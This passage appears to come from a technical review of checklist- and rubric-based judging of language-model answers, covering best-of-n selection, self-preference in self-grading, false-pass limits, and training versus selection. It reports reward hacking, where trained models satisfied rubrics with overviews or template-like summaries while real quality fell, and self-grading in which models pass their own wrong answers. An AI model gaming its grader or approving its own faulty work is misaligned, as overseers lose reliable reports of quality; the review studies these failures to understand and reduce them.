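| Arena-Hard | 72.1 | 73.8 | 74.8 | 76.8 |

C2 won every comparison at the same n. On four of the five tests, C2 with four answers beat the reward model with 16, as the formula would predict for a judge with a much higher correlation. C2 used about 2.4 times as many tokens per judgment, but choosing among four answers instead of 16 saves more tokens than the longer judgments add.

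The comparison has no score for a single answer, so it doesn't show how much selection added. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B scored 70.1 on Arena-Hard without selection. If the settings were the same, C2 gained 4.7 points with four answers and 6.7 with 16. On LogiQA, extra answers barely helped either selector. The samples may have been too similar, or the selectors may have failed to recognise the better ones. Reporting how often at least one sample was correct would distinguish between these explanations.

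Most of C2's advantage probably comes from training, since rubrics from an untrained model helped the same reward model only slightly or made it worse. When the reward model was based on Qwen3-8B, these rubrics raised its average accuracy on four tests of judging from 74.7 to 75.6 percent, while C2 reached 78.5 percent. When it was based on an older model, Tulu3-8B-SFT, they lowered its accuracy from 55.0 to 52.8 percent, while C2 reached 58.3 percent.

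The effect is small on average but varies widely between rubrics. Kawabata and Sugawara had GPT-5 rate rubrics written by untrained Qwen3-8B, partly on how well they distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one. On 300 difficult pairs, the reward model was right 61.0 percent of the time without a rubric, 74.7 percent with a highly rated one and 49.3 percent with a poorly rated one. As with QUBRIC and CDRRM, the ratings depended on knowing which answer was better.

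Kawabata and Sugawara also used both selectors to choose training examples from sets of eight answers. Training on C2's choices produced better models than training on the reward model's, but the length-adjusted advantage on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 6.0 points for Tulu3 and only 2.7 for Qwen3. They suggest that Qwen3 gained less because its answers were less diverse. That would fit the formula, because C2 had improved judging accuracy by similar amounts for both models. But they didn't measure diversity, and Qwen3 also started with a much higher win rate, 37.4 percent compared with Tulu3's 12.8.

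## Whether models pass their own failed answers

The formula for best-of-n selection treats a judge's errors as random noise, but errors in self-grading may not be random. A model that misread a request while writing may misread it again while checking, and it may also grade text that resembles its own more leniently. Either tendency would cause it to pass answers with the mistakes that the checklist is meant to catch.

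### Self-preference with yes/no items

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) is the first systematic study of self-preference in yes/no grading. Twelve models from five families answered the same requests, and each model then judged all twelve sets of answers, one item at a time.

In two of the three tests, a program determines the right verdict. One is IFEval, whose 541 requests include instructions such as using no commas. The other is LiveCodeBench, which has programming problems with hidden test cases. Pombal and colleagues turned 5,685 of these test cases, from 177 problems, into yes/no items.

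They measured each judge's false-pass rate, which is how often it passed items that an answer had actually failed. They divided each judge's rate on its own answers by its average rate on answers from other model families, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table gives the false-pass rates of seven judges in percent.

| Judge | IFEval, own answers | IFEval, other families | LiveCodeBench, own answers | LiveCodeBench, other families |
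|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.9 | 14.9 | 38.0 | 1.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.1 | 18.5 | 19.9 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.9 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.0 | 61.7 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.1 | 70.6 | 77.8 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.9 | 87.6 | 52.3 | 50.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.6 | 95.8 | 13.9 | 9.0 |

On LiveCodeBench, six of the twelve judges were over 50 percent more likely to pass a failed item when the answer was their own. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely, mainly because it almost never passed failed answers from other model families. The effect was much weaker on IFEval, where eleven ratios were above 1 but only two were statistically significant. The highest was GPT-5's 1.47, which is based on 32 failed items, of which GPT-5 passed seven.

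The larger problem on IFEval is general leniency. Gemma 3 4B passed nearly all the items that an answer had actually failed, whoever wrote the answer, yet 89 percent of its verdicts were correct. A judge that passed every item would have been about as accurate, because the answers failed only about 10 percent of the items. A developer who checks only a judge's overall accuracy could easily miss this leniency.

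GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench might be high because strong models make subtler mistakes, which could fool any judge. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped answers by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, but in the fourth, the easiest to grade, it passed none of its own failed answers. On tests that both GPT-5 and a comparable model had failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own answer.

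These controls give strong evidence of self-preference, but they don't show what causes it. GPT-5 may have misunderstood a problem, written a wrong program, and then checked it with the same misunderstanding. Pombal and colleagues also asked nine open-weight judges to guess which answers they had written themselves. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the answers that judges recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. That looks like favouritism, although a model may also recognise an answer because it would reason the same way.

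The third test, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and more than 48,000 items written by people. No program can grade these items, so the standard was a majority vote of five judges, one from each family. After adjusting for each judge's general strictness, the worst case was Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, which gave its own answers almost 11 points too many out of 100. GPT-5 gave its own almost 5 too many, and Llama 4 Maverick gave its own no extra points. Because the standard came from models, some of these differences may be reasonable disagreements rather than errors.

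Items about communication or emergency referrals increased self-preference more than items about accuracy did. Items that describe a fault, such as an invented telephone number (weight −2), increased it slightly.

### Hiding the author's name

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 620 questions from practising physicians. Eight models answered each question. Each model then acted as a judge, scoring all eight anonymised answers from 0 to 5 on five broad criteria and ranking them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed it. All eight judges favoured their own answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so most, by 2.94 positions.

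The rubric made almost no difference. On 100 questions ranked without criteria, the bias was 1.26 positions. Hiding the names didn't reduce the bias either. On 200 questions, it was 1.24 positions with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. The judges evidently respond to something in the text itself, such as its style or choice of evidence. Physicians haven't finished their own review, so the study measures disagreement between models and can't show whose ranking is closer to clinical quality.

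In best-of-n selection, however, one model writes all the candidates, so a general preference for its own work can't lead it to pick one over another. These figures therefore don't directly predict bad selections. The number of bad answers the judge passes is more relevant.

### The ceiling that false passes set

Suppose a share p of the samples for a request is good. The judge passes good samples at rate t and bad ones at rate f. Of all samples, a share pt is good and passes, and a share (1 − p)f is bad and passes. If a program picks at random among the samples that pass, the chance that its choice is good is

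$$P=\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one passes, but it doesn't make a passing sample more likely to be good. For example, if p is 0.3 and t is 0.95, a passing sample has a 0.67 chance of being good when the false-pass rate f is 0.2, and a 0.58 chance when f is 0.3.

Writing the formula in odds shows what the judge contributes:

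$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{t}{f}$$

Keeping only the answers a judge passes multiplies the odds that an answer is good by t/f, where t is the judge's pass rate on good answers and f is its pass rate on bad ones. If the two rates are equal, this factor is 1 and selection adds nothing. Gemma 3 4B passed its own answers on 98.6 percent of the IFEval items it had failed, so its factor on a typical item of this kind can't exceed about 1.01. For GPT-5 on a LiveCodeBench item, the factor could be as high as 53 for answers from other model families but only 2.6 for its own.

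In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) use the same limit. They define "verifier gain" as P minus p, the improvement over a single answer. To test it, they paired 12 models as writers with the same 12 as judges and resampled until the judge passed an answer, up to ten attempts. The predicted gains tracked the real ones, more closely as the number of attempts rose.

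A longer checklist can raise the ceiling if the judge's errors are independent. With f at 0.3 per item, the judge wrongly passes both items for only 9 percent of bad answers that fail two. If every bad answer failed two items, the chance of a good choice in the illustration would rise from 0.58 to 0.82. But many bad answers fail only one item, and one misunderstanding can easily cause two false passes. A judge that gives graded scores can also exceed the ceiling if its scores distinguish good answers from bad ones among those that pass.

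### Leniency and blind spots

A judge can pass a failed answer because it is too lenient in general or because it never detects a particular fault. General leniency mostly harms refinement, while an undetected fault harms both refinement and selection.

A judge that adds the same number of points to every answer leaves their order unchanged. Suppose instead that a judge marking yes/no items recognises every met item but passes each unmet one with the same probability f. An answer with u unmet items out of K then has an expected score of K − (1 − f)u. The best answer still has the highest expected score, but the gaps shrink. If f is 0.3, a lead of two items becomes an expected lead of 1.4, which chance errors or ties can more easily hide. If f is close to 1, almost every answer ties.

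Refinement suffers more than selection because it depends on the verdict itself, not on how answers compare. If a draft has one unmet item, the same judge ends the loop 30 percent of the time before the model has tried to repair anything. In RefineBench, even the models that received no verdicts stopped revising while most of their answers were incomplete.

In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on the five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. A developer who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the model was hard on itself.

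If a judge never detects that a notice exceeds a 40-word limit, more rounds of refinement can't fix the length. In best-of-n selection, the judge scores a 47-word notice the same as a short one on the length item, and the longer notice has more room to satisfy the other items. The judge can therefore choose an overlong notice repeatedly. This does the most harm when some of the samples are within the limit.

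The best evidence on the difference comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested six small open-weight models that read both images and text. Each model answered questions about medical images and then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0 percent of their wrong answers.

Jin and colleagues then had every model judge every other model's wrong answers, and separated three effects: how lenient the judge was in general, how convincing the writer's errors were, and whether judge and writer were the same model. All six models accepted their own errors more readily, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At these ratios, a judge that accepts half of another model's comparable errors would accept between 70 and 90 percent of its own.

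The models then solved the question again without seeing the first answer. In 79.0 percent of cases, the new answer was the same as the original error or compatible with it. This points to a shared blind spot, since an answer the model doesn't see can't influence it.

Over five turns of self-correction, between 66.9 and 96.0 percent of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong at the end and accepted by the models. The models corrected only 1.5 to 5.9 percent. These results probably overstate the problem for ordinary text requests, because in another test by Jin and colleagues, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones.

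### Whether checking is easier than writing

The main argument for self-grading is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. For example, counting the words in a notice is easier than fitting all the needed information into 40 words. A model could therefore recognise a good answer even if it writes one only occasionally.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) quantified this idea as the generation-verification gap, which is how much accuracy rises when a model's own verdicts are used to filter or reweight its answers. They sampled 128 answers per question. For simple pass/fail filtering, the gap equals verifier gain.

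The gap depended heavily on the task. On trivia questions it was below one percentage point for every size of Qwen2, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, because checking an answer requires the same facts as producing it. On small Sudoku puzzles, checking should be much easier than solving, but this helps only if the model can carry out the check. The three smaller versions gained nothing. The largest solved only 8.8 percent of the puzzles, but filtering its answers by its own verdicts added 17.0 points.

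Checklists contain both kinds of item. "Is it 40 words or fewer?" is like the Sudoku puzzles, and "Is this the building's correct telephone number?" is like the trivia questions.

In the same year, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) reported a more pessimistic result. GPT-4 had to make 24 from four numbers, colour the points of a graph so that no neighbours match, and plan how to stack blocks. A "mystery" version of the block task disguised the names of objects and actions. The study compared GPT-4's checks of its own answers with those of a program that is always correct. The table shows the percentage of 100 problems solved.

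| Task | One answer | GPT-4 judges and revises | Program reports the first error | Program checks up to 15 fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocks | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery blocks | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

Self-judging lowered the score on three of the four tasks, and leniency was not the main cause. In a separate test of GPT-4's verdicts on graph colouring, the model rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions and passed 25 of 382 wrong ones. Of the 30 solutions it passed, five (17 percent) were correct, compared with 24 percent of all the solutions. GPT-4 passed a smaller share of correct solutions than of wrong ones (t < f in the formula), so a pass was evidence that the solution was wrong.

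Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having enough guesses and a reliable checker, and that the content of the criticism adds little. The last two columns only partly support this. Feedback made almost no difference on graph colouring or mystery blocks, but it added 10 points on making 24 and 19 points on the ordinary block task.

A separate self-check helps later models no more than it helped GPT-4, although they check their work far better. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that self-verification gave the smallest gains, while verification by a model from another family gave the largest. Models that solved more problems were also more likely to pass their own wrong answers.

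A likely reason is that newer models already check their work while they write. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96 percent of Qwen3's outputs, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The errors left at the end are then those that the model's own checking missed.

The pattern is similar in hard mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at finding errors in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. All three models found errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three.

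Self-checking does help on some tasks. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that, for several models, self-checking was better at telling right from wrong answers on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, than the average probability the model had assigned to the words of its answer. The advantage narrowed considerably against a stronger measure that also needs no second pass.

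Evidence also suggests that models don't favor their own drafts over corrected versions. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) collected 85 drafts that had failed an IFEval instruction and found a small edit to each that the official checking program confirmed as a fix. The model that had written the draft rejected the fix 15.3 percent of the time, while a model from another family rejected it 20.4 percent of the time. The difference could be due to chance, and the other models varied widely in strictness.

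The study covers older, mid-tier models and simple edits, but it suggests that self-grading fails mainly at the step of finding faults. Models usually accept a specific correction once one is available, which is consistent with the large gains from guided refinement in RefineBench.

### Other judges, several judges and programs

The simplest remedy is to use a different judge, preferably a stronger one from another family. When Song and colleagues had Qwen2-72B instead of Qwen2-7B judge Qwen2-7B's answers to school mathematics problems, the gap rose from 2.0 to 5.3 points. A related judge may still miss some of the same errors as the writer. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's ratio for answers by GPT-OSS-120B, the other OpenAI model, was still about 12.

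A second model can also raise many false alarms. In the review sessions analysed in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reviewers from other models found 771 real errors but also reported 1,988 false ones. About half of the real errors they found were major, compared with a third of those found by same-model reviewers. In refinement, so many false alarms could make an already strong draft worse.

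Pombal and colleagues combined the votes of the largest judge from each of the five families. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's answers and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On IFEval, no individual reduction was statistically significant.

Voting works best when judges make different mistakes. If five judges each pass a bad answer 30 percent of the time, independently, a majority will pass it only 16 percent of the time. In the earlier illustration, if each judge passes 95 percent of good answers, voting would raise the chance of choosing a good answer from 58 to 72 percent. It would also need five times as many judging calls, and it would not improve the choice if the judges always made the same mistakes.

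Real judges fall somewhere in between. Pombal and colleagues found that on items all twelve writers had failed, where the right verdict was always "no", the five judges still agreed with one another more than chance would predict, so they tended to pass the same failures. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort on IFEval slightly improved its accuracy but left its self-preference about the same, so longer thinking wasn't a substitute for a vote.

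For items that a program can check, a program is clearly better than any of these judges. A few lines of code can count words or find commas, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the answer. Most of the open-weight judges passed more than 70 percent of failed IFEval items, all of which code could have checked. A developer could have the model mark which checklist items code can check, send those to a program, and leave the rest to a judge.

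Some of the remaining items become easier if the judge must gather evidence before giving a verdict. Jin and colleagues built MirageCheck, a procedure for rechecking answers that the model has already accepted. The model first answers the question again to produce a rival answer, then identifies a visible detail that would distinguish the two. A fresh call examines the image for that detail without access to either answer. A final call decides which answer the recorded evidence supports, and the program withdraws the acceptance unless that answer is the original.

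The same model performs every step, so the method needs no second judge. It lowered false acceptance by 14.6 points compared with the best alternative that judged without relying on the proposed answer. A preliminary version of the extra check withdrew 23.9 percent of false acceptances, but also 12.1 percent of correct ones. For the water notice, a similar check would use one call to copy out the telephone number and another to look for it in the request. This would catch the invented number even if the judge thought the notice looked complete.

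A developer who can change the model's weights can also train it to check its own solutions. Chen and colleagues did this in their work on self-verification. Even small models became much more accurate at checking their solutions, and the skill carried over to solutions written by another model.

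## How selection and training change what a model says

Best-of-n selection and training both make high-scoring answers more common, but only training changes the model's weights. One way to compare them is to treat the model as a probability distribution over possible answers to a request and measure how far each method shifts that distribution.

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the original distribution and q the new one, it is

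$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The logarithm measures how much more likely the new distribution makes an answer y, and the sum averages this over answers drawn from that distribution. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. Suppose a model starts half of its emails with a greeting. If a change makes it always include the greeting and alters nothing else, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Developers usually want a small divergence, as a sign that the model has kept its other abilities.

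### Reweighting by rank or by score

Let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer y. For y to win among n samples, it must be one of them, and the other n − 1 must all score lower, which happens with probability uⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n selection therefore returns y with probability

$$\pi_n(y)=n\,u(y)^{\,n-1}\,\pi_0(y)$$

where π₀ is the original model. With 16 samples, the top answer becomes 16 times as likely as before and an answer at the 90th percentile about 3.3 times, while the median answer almost disappears.

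Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, give this formula and derive a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for four samples and 1.84 for 16. They assume that no two answers have the same score and that each answer is very improbable. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the expression is only an upper bound, although earlier papers had often treated it as always exact. If no answer has a probability above δ, the true divergence is at most 2n(n − 1)δ below the bound. Long answers are easily improbable enough to make this difference small, but one-word answers may not be.

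Many training methods maximise the average score minus a penalty, β times the divergence from the original model. For a single request, the exact solution is

$$\pi_\beta(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\,\text{score}(y)/\beta}$$

A smaller β allows a larger change. The solution assumes that training reaches the best possible distribution for every request. Real training adjusts one set of weights on many requests at once, so it only approximates those distributions.

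Selection uses only the order of the scores, whereas the training target depends on the gaps between them. If two answers score 0.8 and 0.6 and β is 0.1, training should multiply the odds of the higher-scoring one by e², or about 7. Doubling both scores would raise that factor to about 55 but wouldn't change which answer is selected.

Gui and colleagues worked out which distribution would most often beat the original model at any given divergence from it, and best-of-n came within one percentage point of that distribution's win rate. They counted a win whenever the new answer had the higher score, so best-of-n is efficient at raising the score for a given divergence. The result would apply to quality only if the score were accurate. They also found that models with similar estimated divergence could write answers of very different lengths, which makes divergence a poor guide to visible changes.

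A variant called soft best-of-n picks one of the n samples at random, with higher-scoring samples more likely to be chosen. Its output distribution approaches the training target as n grows. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) shows that the divergence of soft best-of-n never exceeds that of the target.

### When the score comes from a yes/no list

Checklist scores can tie, which violates the assumption that no two answers do. Suppose 30 percent of a model's samples pass every item. If the pool contains any passing answers, selection returns one of them at random. Taking the first tied answer, as Zhang and colleagues did in their study of single-call judging, has the same effect because the samples are in no particular order. The divergence from the model's original distribution therefore can't exceed ln(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats.

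The table compares this with scores that never tie. For simplicity, all the answers that fail at least one item also count as tied.

| Samples | Chance that at least one passes | Divergence, pass or fail | Divergence, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 76% | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 99.7% | 1.18 | 1.84 |
| 64 | almost 100% | 1.20 | 3.17 |

Samples beyond about the first 16 add almost nothing. Beirami and colleagues give a similar example with two equally likely outcomes, where the divergence never exceeds ln 2, although the usual formula grows without limit as the number of samples increases.

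Training on the same pass/fail score has the same ceiling, because the target also approaches a random passing answer as β shrinks. Choosing among four samples gives the same distribution here as ideal training with β at about 0.5, since a score with only two values separates answers the same way whether a method uses ranks or the gaps between scores. A reward equal to the fraction of items passed would treat near misses differently, but neither method could distinguish between two answers that pass every item.

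### What training adds and where refinement fits

Selection can't return an answer that the model doesn't sample. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely. So if an answer appears once in 1,000 samples, best-of-16 will return it at most 1.6 percent of the time, however good it is.

Like selection, the ideal training target only multiplies the original probabilities. In practice, though, reinforcement learning works in steps and samples from the updated model at each one. A rare kind of answer can become slightly more common after one step, appear more often in the next batch and receive more reward. Because all requests share the same weights, what the model learns can also carry over to requests that were not in the training data. Selection has to repeat all of its computation for every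 request.

A developer can train a model to imitate best-of-n selection, so that it needs only one sample per request. When Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the winning answers alone, it improved only slightly. Their method also trains on the worst of the n answers, and the resulting model won much more often without large changes in answer length.

Refinement, like selection, doesn't change the model permanently, but the limit that n sets on selection doesn't apply to it. Given its draft and the checklist items that the draft failed, the model may write an answer it would almost never have produced on the first try. In RefineBench, 4.7 percent of LLaMA-3.1-70B's first answers were complete, compared with 69.7 percent after four guided revisions. Best-of-n selection with a perfect judge would have needed at least 25 samples to match that, and probably many more, because the failures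 clustered in hard problems. A checklist the model writes itself adds less new information than RefineBench's checklists did, so it should change the answers less.

There is some evidence that training makes a model answer as if the rubric were in its prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. At intervals, they had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrank as the answers improved. Within each training run, its correlation with the scores given by three stronger judges was between 0.91 and 0.97.

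This suggests that training and refinement have partly the same effect, training by changing the model's default behavior and refinement by giving it the criteria. However, a correlation can't show how much of the improvement came from that shift. The rubric was also in the prompt from the start, so the test is closer to writing criteria first than to revising a draft.

### Checklist training in practice

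Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 130,000 real requests from WildChat. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote the checklists and judged the answers. It read answers of varying quality from four smaller models, wrote checklist items describing how they could fail, and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100.

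The model being trained then wrote two answers to each request. The judge scored each answer 25 times on every checklist item, from 0 to 100, and a program averaged the scores. Where code could check an item exactly, the program averaged the code's result with the judge's. Viswanathan and colleagues kept the 40 percent of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained on them with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Training on the best and worst of two samples in this way is much like the imitation method of Gui and colleagues with n = 2.

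The table compares the result with two other sources of preferences: the same 72B judge without a checklist, and Skywork, a specially trained reward model. All figures are percentages. The first three tests measure instruction following, and the last two measure win rates on general requests.

| Test | Before training | Judge, no checklist | Skywork | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict, all instructions met | 72.5 | 68.9 | 68.0 | 72.6 |
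| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 36.2 | 33.4 | 41.5 | 37.1 |

The checklist was the only source that didn't lower any of these scores. It helped most on InFoBench and FollowBench, while Skywork was better on general requests. The comparison with the same judge is the most informative because it rules out the possibility that any feedback from a 72B model would have helped. That judge was a weak baseline, though. In one example, it gave 100 points both to a correct Spanish translation and to a garbled string in several languages.

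Seeing sample answers before writing the checklist also mattered here. Checklists written from the request alone raised the InFoBench score just as much, to 84.3, but the FollowBench score reached only 72.8 and the average IFEval score fell slightly below its starting point. This fits what Shen and colleagues found when they tested judges, although Viswanathan and colleagues used samples from several models, which a model working alone wouldn't have.

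Grading took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, and training took about three more. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut grading to 40 hours but made results on FollowBench somewhat worse. The initial grading covered only 260,000 answers. A service that graded four samples for every request in the same way, to choose among them, would reach that number after 65,000 requests.

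### When a higher score means a worse answer

In early runs, Viswanathan and colleagues' models sometimes satisfied the checklist with an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added one item to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly, stay on topic, and use a suitable tone.

Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or falls. It can happen under selection as well as training. Suppose 2 percent of samples contain a flaw that leads the judge to score them above every sound answer. Selection would return a flawed answer 8 percent of the time with four samples, 28 percent with 16 and 73 percent with 64. The sound answers it returns also get better as the number of samples grows, so average quality may rise at first and then fall. *From Curiosity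 to Caution* (2026) shows this rise and fall in experiments with ordinary best-of-n selection.

Quality doesn't always decline as selection gets stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four patterns: quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The normal model used earlier for the expected gain always gives the first pattern when the judge's scores correlate positively with quality, because it doesn't allow the judge's errors to be concentrated among the highest-scoring responses.

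A yes/no checklist has a maximum score, which limits both the benefit of selection and the harm from flawed answers that pass by mistake. If 30 percent of samples pass correctly and another 2 percent pass by mistake, about 6 percent of the passing answers are flawed, no matter how many samples the model writes. This limit disappears when the list is so hard that no sound sample passes every item, because a flawed answer that passes by mistake can then outscore every sound one.

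Training can do more damage than selection because it can make a rare trick common in the model's answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to questions from other datasets. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 to about 46 percent by step 600.

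A judge that was too lenient by a fixed amount could not make the curves move in opposite directions. The stronger judge could still have become less accurate as the answers changed, but the answers also became more uniform and template-like. A model that learns to open every response with a tidy summary can meet the "well-organised" criterion on every request.

Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step. With about half the items missing, the average score given by the stronger judge late in training rose from 50.4 to 57.4 percent on science and from 28.2 to 30.1 percent on medicine. The best scores reached during training barely changed, so stopping at the peak would have worked at least as well. But finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much per token. Another method, which gives more weight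 to items whose verdicts vary between answers, did worse than the unmodified rubric. DIVA rests on a similar idea, so it may have the same weakness.

A better training judge also helps. Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B as training judges. On medical questions, the share of newly passed items that all three reference judges rejected grew from 39 to 65 percent with GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with GPT-OSS-120B. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only one part of a two-part requirement, inferred statements that the answer never made, or passed answers that addressed the right topic without making the required claim.

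Accurate verdicts can't make up for an incomplete rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three reference judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 percent of the rubric weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9 percent was on checking facts or avoiding faults. The judges aren't necessarily more reliable without a rubric, but a drop in factual correctness is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

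Zhang and colleagues found growing gains from best-of-n, but they could have missed a similar reversal because their outside grader used the same rubric as the selecting judge. Their prompt tells the judge to consider correctness and not to reward length, which should help. The number of samples also limits what selection can do. If a trick appears in one sample out of 1,000, at most 4 percent of the answers chosen from 40 samples could contain it, whereas training could spread it to almost all answers. This limit does not protect against common faults, such as unnecessary length.

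### Whether the judge that selects best also trains best

Zhang and colleagues used rubric judges for training as well as for selection and revision, but their study doesn't settle whether training or selection helped more. Only one judge, GPT-OSS-20B, was used for both training and selection, and its task changed from judging separate items in training to giving each answer one overall score in selection. The training tables also have no scores for the untrained models.

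A more accurate judge doesn't always train a better model. Zhang and colleagues trained two small models with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to one request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GPT-OSS-20B's 0-to-10 ratings were less accurate than its yes/no verdicts, but they produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. A likely reason is that GRPO gets no training signal when all the answers in a group tie, which happens less often with ratings. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

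The order in which the judge wrote its output also mattered. The table gives each trained model's average score, out of 100, on four tests.

| Trained model | Judge | Reason before verdict | Verdict before reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 27.0 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 28.9 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 41.2 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | 41.5 | 42.0 |

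Training with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge worked better than training with the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B when the judge gave its reason before its verdict, but Qwen2.5-3B did at least as well when the verdict came first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a poor reason and then base its verdict on it.

It is hard to predict how useful a judge will be at inference time from its verdicts on separate checklist items. One round of revision raised scores in all eight of Zhang and colleagues' settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points, and the gains were larger with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge than with GPT-OSS-20B in every comparison. Qwen3-30B-A3B also gave better results in beam search, where the judge scores unfinished answers and the model continues only the most promising ones. Yet Mahmoud and colleagues found it very lenient on separate items. On medical questions, 37.1 percent of its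 verdicts were false passes, compared with 5.0 percent for GPT-OSS-20B. The two studies used different prompts and perhaps different versions of the model. Still, a judge that is far too lenient on yes/no items can give useful advice or rank whole answers well.

Viswanathan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the best method for selecting answers may not be the best for training. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers, the Skywork reward model was right on 89.9 percent of the hard chat pairs, compared with 80.7 percent for checklist scores. Skywork also did better on safety and reasoning. But training on Skywork's preferences gave worse results than training on checklist preferences on all three tests of instruction following. The RewardBench comparison isn't entirely fair to the checklists, because those used for it were written without sample answers.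 RewardBench also doesn't test choosing among samples from the model being trained.

Selection and training require different things of a judge. For selection, the judge has to recognise the best answer in a pool from a fixed model. Training requires it to draw useful distinctions across the whole group of answers, and to stay reliable as those answers change in response to its verdicts. A judge with a rare blind spot could therefore select well from a frozen model's samples but work poorly for training, because training would make answers that exploit the blind spot increasingly common.

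## The same rubrics with frozen and with updated weights

The studies so far used different models, judges or tests for training and for inference, which makes the two uses of a checklist hard to compare. *SERPO*, by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), tested both uses on the same models and requests. This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who tested judges on research agents. Their method is a form of test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the requests it has to answer, without reference answers or outside feedback. Earlier methods of this kind reward an answer for agreeing with the majority. That suits multiple-choice questions but not medical advice, where good answers differ in wording and an omission shared by most answers can be rewarded.

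### How the SERPO loop works

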